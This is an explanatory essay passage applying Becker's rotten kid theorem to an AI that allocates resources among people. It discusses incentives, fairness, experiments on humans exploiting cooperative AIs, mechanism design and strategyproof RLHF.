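Friedman's parent has to observe how happy the two kids are. An AI that people consulted every day might be better at this than their relatives. Better information would not make utility transferable, though, because Bergstrom's condition depends on what people prefer and how their actions affect them. When the condition fails, a head who measures wellbeing accurately can be easier to exploit.

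The mother who maximized √u₁ + √u₂, for example, rewarded Tom's quarrels because she saw that they had halved the wellbeing Jane got from money. If an AI had the same aim but saw only the money, it would divide the family's remaining 90 equally. Tom would lose 5 by quarrelling, so he would leave Jane alone.

Designers can choose the AI's aims, an option that parents lack. Dijkstra's conditions guarantee the first best for every possible altruist, but a particular altruist may not need them. For example, designers could make the AI equalize people's wellbeing, like the mother whose quarrelsome son ended up 20 worse off. If the AI always had enough resources to do this, Tom would do what it wanted even if utility were not transferable. But it would have to equalize wellbeing rather than income, and income is much easier to observe.

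### A person deciding whether to learn a skill

Suppose that Tom and Jane earn 20 each and that the AI has 60 to give away. It tops up whoever is worse off until the money runs out, so both end up with 50. Tom could learn a skill that would raise his earnings by 30, but the effort would be as bad for him as losing 20. The skill is worth learning, since the extra earnings outweigh the effort by 10.

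If the AI compares incomes after Tom has decided, he won't learn the skill. If he did, he would earn 50, and the AI would give him 15 and Jane 45, so that each had 65. After subtracting 20 for the effort, he would be worse off than if he had done nothing.

| What the AI does | Tom's wellbeing without the skill | Tom's wellbeing with the skill | Jane's wellbeing if Tom learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
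| Evens out incomes afterwards | 50 | 45 | 65 |
| Evens out wellbeing afterwards | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Gives each of them 30 beforehand | 50 | 60 | 50 |

An AI that evened out wellbeing would count Tom's effort as a loss and share that loss between them, just as it shared his extra pay. He would learn the skill, and both would gain 5. But the AI would have to know how much he disliked the effort. If he convinced it that the effort had lowered his wellbeing by 30, it would give them 30 each, and his wellbeing would be 60 instead of 55.

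If the AI gave them 30 each beforehand, it wouldn't need to know anything about the effort, because Tom would keep everything he earned. But Jane would get no share of his gain, and the AI would have nothing left if one of them fell ill.

The AI that evens out incomes discourages modest improvements more than large ones. Tom keeps half of any increase in his earnings up to 60. Beyond that, he has more than Jane even after the AI gives her its whole fund, so he keeps the rest. In a larger group, he would keep much less of a modest increase. If Tom and 999 others each earned 20, and the AI had 30 per person to distribute, earning another 30 would make Tom only 0.03 better off.

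AI help may also discourage learning in people who aren't acting strategically. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports this effect in experiments with short cognitive exercises. If people give up sooner simply because help is available, changing when the AI gives them money would not solve the problem.

### Serving an unfair distribution

Even where the theorem holds, it does not protect against a head with bad judgment. Suppose Tom and Jane earn 10 each, and an AI with 80 to give wants Tom to have four fifths of the total. Tom ends up with 80 and Jane with 20. If Jane can give up 6 to bring Tom 12, she will, because the total rises to 106 and her fifth of it to 21.2.

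The outcome is efficient and is the AI's first best, and Jane cooperates willingly, but none of this makes it fair. Her interests match the AI's on how large the total should be, but not on how to divide it. Anyone who wanted an AI to play the head's part would have to settle that question separately, for example by asking people which division they preferred.

### How people treat a cooperative AI

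The theorem assumes that people are selfish, but real people often treat each other better than selfish people would. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they also treat AI this way. In nine online experiments, people played a game once, for small sums of money, against either an anonymous human or an AI.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for himself with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth 2 cents. When the first player was a human who had trusted them, 75% of second players chose the equal division. When the first player was an AI that had trusted them, 34% did.

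The second players had not expected the AI to be less cooperative than a human. Before the game, 79% predicted that a human would trust them, and 83% predicted that an AI would. The AI imitated people, cooperating as often as human players had in the same role.

Karpus and colleagues also checked whether people simply wanted to beat a machine. In the Stag Hunt game, a player who expects his partner to cooperate can finish ahead of her by defecting, but he earns 50 points instead of 100. People cooperated about as often with AI as with humans in this game. They took advantage of the AI in games where doing so earned them more points.

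The clearest case of exploitation came from a new three-decision game called Reciprocity. At the second decision, a player can be kind to her partner at some risk to herself and without any chance of earning more. The partner then chooses between splitting four stars equally and keeping them all, with each star worth 50 cents. When a human had been kind to them, 43% of players shared equally, compared with 22% when an AI had been. Players who kept everything also felt less guilty when the partner was an AI. Only about 50 people in each group reached this last decision.

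In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions into Japanese and compared the results with the earlier American ones.

| Game | Country | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | United States | 75% | 34% |
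| Trust (second player) | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | United States | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | United States | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (last decision) | United States | 43% | 22% |

The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit AI too, though perhaps less, but they found no significant sign of such exploitation. Japanese players who had taken advantage of an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

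The abstract of the Japanese study calls the exploitation "absent in Japan", which is a little too strong. In the Trust game, Japanese participants' cooperation rate was still 10 percentage points lower with AI, which could be chance or a real difference. The evidence that the two countries differ is good for the Trust game but weak for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two countries are also too few to tell which features of a culture matter.

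These results don't contradict the theorem, because the AI in the Trust game, like King Lear, moves first and has nothing to give afterwards. Suppose instead that it cared about both players' points equally and had another 120 to share at the end. If the human chose 70 each, the two of them would have 260 in all and he would end up with 130. If he took the 100, they would have 220 and he would end up with 110, so even someone who felt no guilt would choose the equal division.

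The experiments suggest that an AI needs the last word more than a human giver does. A mother who gets the order of moves wrong can still hope that her children will be ashamed to exploit her mistake. An AI could rely on shame much less, at least in the United States. Karpus and colleagues point out that an AI doesn't benefit from money, and that people might behave differently if its losses clearly fell on somebody else. They told some players that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still took advantage of it in the Trust game. An AI that handed out help would usually be spending what other people could have had, so harming it would harm them.

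### An AI that divides what people contribute

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues (2022) gave an AI the last move in an online investment game. Players received unequal sums and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and the AI then divided it among them. The researchers had trained the AI to find a rule that players would vote for. Its rule reduced the initial inequality, penalized people who contributed little, and won a majority vote against a rule designed by humans.

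Becker's theorem helps to explain why an AI that evens out the players' payoffs in this game might also increase their contributions. If the players started with equal sums and the AI equalized what they ended up with, as a parent might share out winnings at home, even selfish players would contribute everything.

Now suppose that there are four players, that the fund doubles contributions, and that Tom starts with 10 and the others with 2 each. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows to 32 and each player gets 8. Tom would rather keep his 10, which the AI cannot touch. The other three still contribute, and they end up with 4 each. If the AI had committed to paying Tom 14 and the others 6 each in return for full contributions, all four would have been better off. But once the money was in the fund, an AI that cared only about equality would prefer to give everyone 8. The AI can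 therefore solve this problem only if it is bound by a rule fixed in advance.

The rule that won the vote also differed from pure equality by depending on what people had contributed. In a later experiment by Koster and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, the AI's allocations likewise depended on contributions. It handed out a shared resource that players could either keep or return with interest, and it learned to give less for a while to players who had kept it. Both AIs used their allocations to influence people's behaviour, whereas Becker's head influences it only as a side effect of caring how people end up.

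### Helping everyone or only the cooperative

An AI could also help people who had done nothing to deserve it, in the hope that they would follow its example. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, compared this policy with a stricter one in a simulated population of humans and AIs. In the simplest version of their model, a player who cooperates loses c and his partner gains b. "Samaritan" AIs cooperate with everyone, while "discriminatory" AIs cooperate only with cooperators, whom they can always identify in the model.

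The simulated humans don't look ahead like Becker's kids. From time to time, one of them compares his payoff, f_A, with another player's, f_B, and copies that player with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

He copies almost at random when β is close to zero, but when β is large he copies almost anyone doing better than he is and hardly ever anyone doing worse.

A Samaritan AI gives people no reason to cooperate. Defectors receive its help without paying for it, so they are always better off than cooperators by c. Cooperation can spread only because people sometimes copy the AI, even though they lose by it. In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone, the general condition that Booker and colleagues derive implies that all humans end up cooperating if the share of AIs is greater than

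1 − e^(−βc)

The simplified formula they print for this case is different, but it doesn't follow from the general one.

With Discriminatory AIs, people can gain by cooperating. If α is the share of AIs in the population, a cooperator's payoff is αb − c higher than a defector's. Cooperation therefore spreads when α is greater than c/b, however strongly people respond to payoffs.

| Response to payoffs (β) | Share of Samaritan AIs needed | Share of Discriminatory AIs needed |
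|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

The table uses a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Simulations with 100 humans show the same pattern. Samaritan AIs produced more cooperation than Discriminatory AIs when people responded weakly to payoffs, but less when people responded strongly. Results were similar for Samaritan AIs when players met only their neighbours on a grid or in a network with a few highly connected members.

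Tom, who always does what benefits him most, is like a human with a very large β, so Samaritan AIs would have almost no effect on him. In the model, these AIs work well only if people follow an AI's example against their own interests. The American results in the Trust game make this doubtful, since two thirds of the players took advantage of an AI that had just cooperated with them.

### Telling an AI what one wants

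So far, the AI has learned about people by watching what happens to them. It could also ask them, but they might lie. Suppose an AI chooses a day out for Tom and Jane by adding up the values they report. Tom values the park at 5 and the pool at 6, while Jane values the park at 8 and the pool at 3. If both are honest, the AI chooses the park, by 13 to 9. If Tom says the pool is worth 20 to him, the AI chooses the pool, so he gains 1 and Jane loses 5.

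Becker's theorem doesn't prevent this. Under the theorem, Tom has a reason to increase the total to be shared, but the AI can compensate Jane only for losses it knows about, and Tom has misled it about who gained what. Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory, implies that the problem is hard to avoid. When there are at least three possible outcomes, any rule that lets more than one person influence the choice will sometimes reward people for acting strategically, unless the rule leaves the choice partly to chance or limits the choice to two outcomes.

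Fickinger and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied an AI that serves several people and has to work out what they want. In their main example, each person first chooses among several options for himself. The AI infers their preferences from these choices and then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs. The order of moves is the same as in Becker's family, but here the people's actions are also evidence of their preferences.

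This means people have to act against their own preferences to mislead the AI. If Tom wants the AI to believe that he loves swimming, he has to spend his own days at the pool. Suppose this lowers his payoff by 2 a day for ten days, and misleading the AI later raises it by 1 a day. He gains only if the AI goes on choosing for him for more than 20 days. Fickinger and colleagues found that people have less reason to mislead the AI when they earn a large enough part of their payoffs through their own choices. An AI that took over most of people's decisions would lose this protection.

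The same difficulty arises when developers train language models on people's judgments of which answers are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening et al., 2025) shows that existing methods give raters a reason to misreport their judgments, and that a single strategic rater can push the model arbitrarily far from what would be best for the group. It also proves that, in the worst case, a method that prevents this by making honesty every rater's best strategy produces a policy k times worse than the best possible one, where k is the number of raters.

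Kleine Buening and colleagues base their own method on medians, which are harder to manipulate than averages. If three people want a room at 17, 20 and 26 degrees, the average is 21. The third person can raise it to his preferred 26 by asking for 41. The median is 20 and stays there however much he exaggerates, but it also stays there if he is ill and badly needs the warmth. Under suitable assumptions about the data, they show that their method is approximately strategyproof, meaning that raters can gain little by misreporting their preferences, and that it approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and judgments grow.

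### Would it help if people were altruists?

Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, prove that for one kind of altruism, an AI or any other planner does worse with people who care about each other than with selfish people. One might expect the reverse if selfishness makes people misreport.

They study Berge equilibrium. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, each player does the best he can for himself, given what the others do. In a Berge equilibrium, the others do the best they can for each player, given what he does. Two selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tom and Jane, both defect, although both would be better off cooperating. In the Berge equilibrium they both cooperate, because Tom helps Jane most by cooperating, whatever she does, and she helps him most in the same way.

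A planner, however, has to design rules without knowing what people want. Savva and colleagues require the rules to produce exactly the outcomes the planner would choose, whatever people's preferences are. They also require a weak form of efficiency, which excludes an outcome only if there is another that everyone prefers. They prove that if people can rank the outcomes in any order without ties, a planner facing Berge altruists can meet both requirements only by always giving the same person what he wants most.

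A vote among three people shows the source of the problem. Tom, Jane and Ann must go to either the park or the pool, and the planner wants them to go wherever most of them prefer. On Monday, only Jane prefers the pool. On Tuesday, Ann prefers it too, and only Tom still prefers the park. Suppose the planner has found rules under which their messages lead to the park on Monday and the pool on Tuesday.

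The rules must also cover the case where Tom sends his Tuesday message while Jane and Ann send their Monday ones. If the outcome is the pool, Tom and Ann would have sent those messages on Monday for Jane's sake. If the outcome is the park, Jane and Ann would have sent them on Tuesday for Tom's sake. Neither outcome works, so no such rules exist.

With selfish people, the planner can let this combination lead to the park. Tom already gets the park on Monday, so he has nothing to gain by changing his message, and on Tuesday nobody could produce the combination alone. Majority rule also meets the conditions under which, as Eric Maskin showed, a planner can find rules that work for selfish groups of three or more. Savva and colleagues prove more generally that planners can achieve everything with selfish people that they can achieve with Berge altruists, and more, and they call the difference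 an "altruism tax".

This theorem is about altruistic group members, while Becker's is about an altruistic head and selfish members, so the result is no objection to putting a benevolent AI in the head's place. It does count against the idea that such an AI would necessarily find generous people easier to serve, but the result depends on the kind of generosity. Savva and colleagues cite a 2012 article by Serkan Kucuksenel about people who care about one another's payoffs in the ordinary way, as Becker's head does. He found that when such people are more altruistic, the amount of shared goods they provide is closer to the efficient level.
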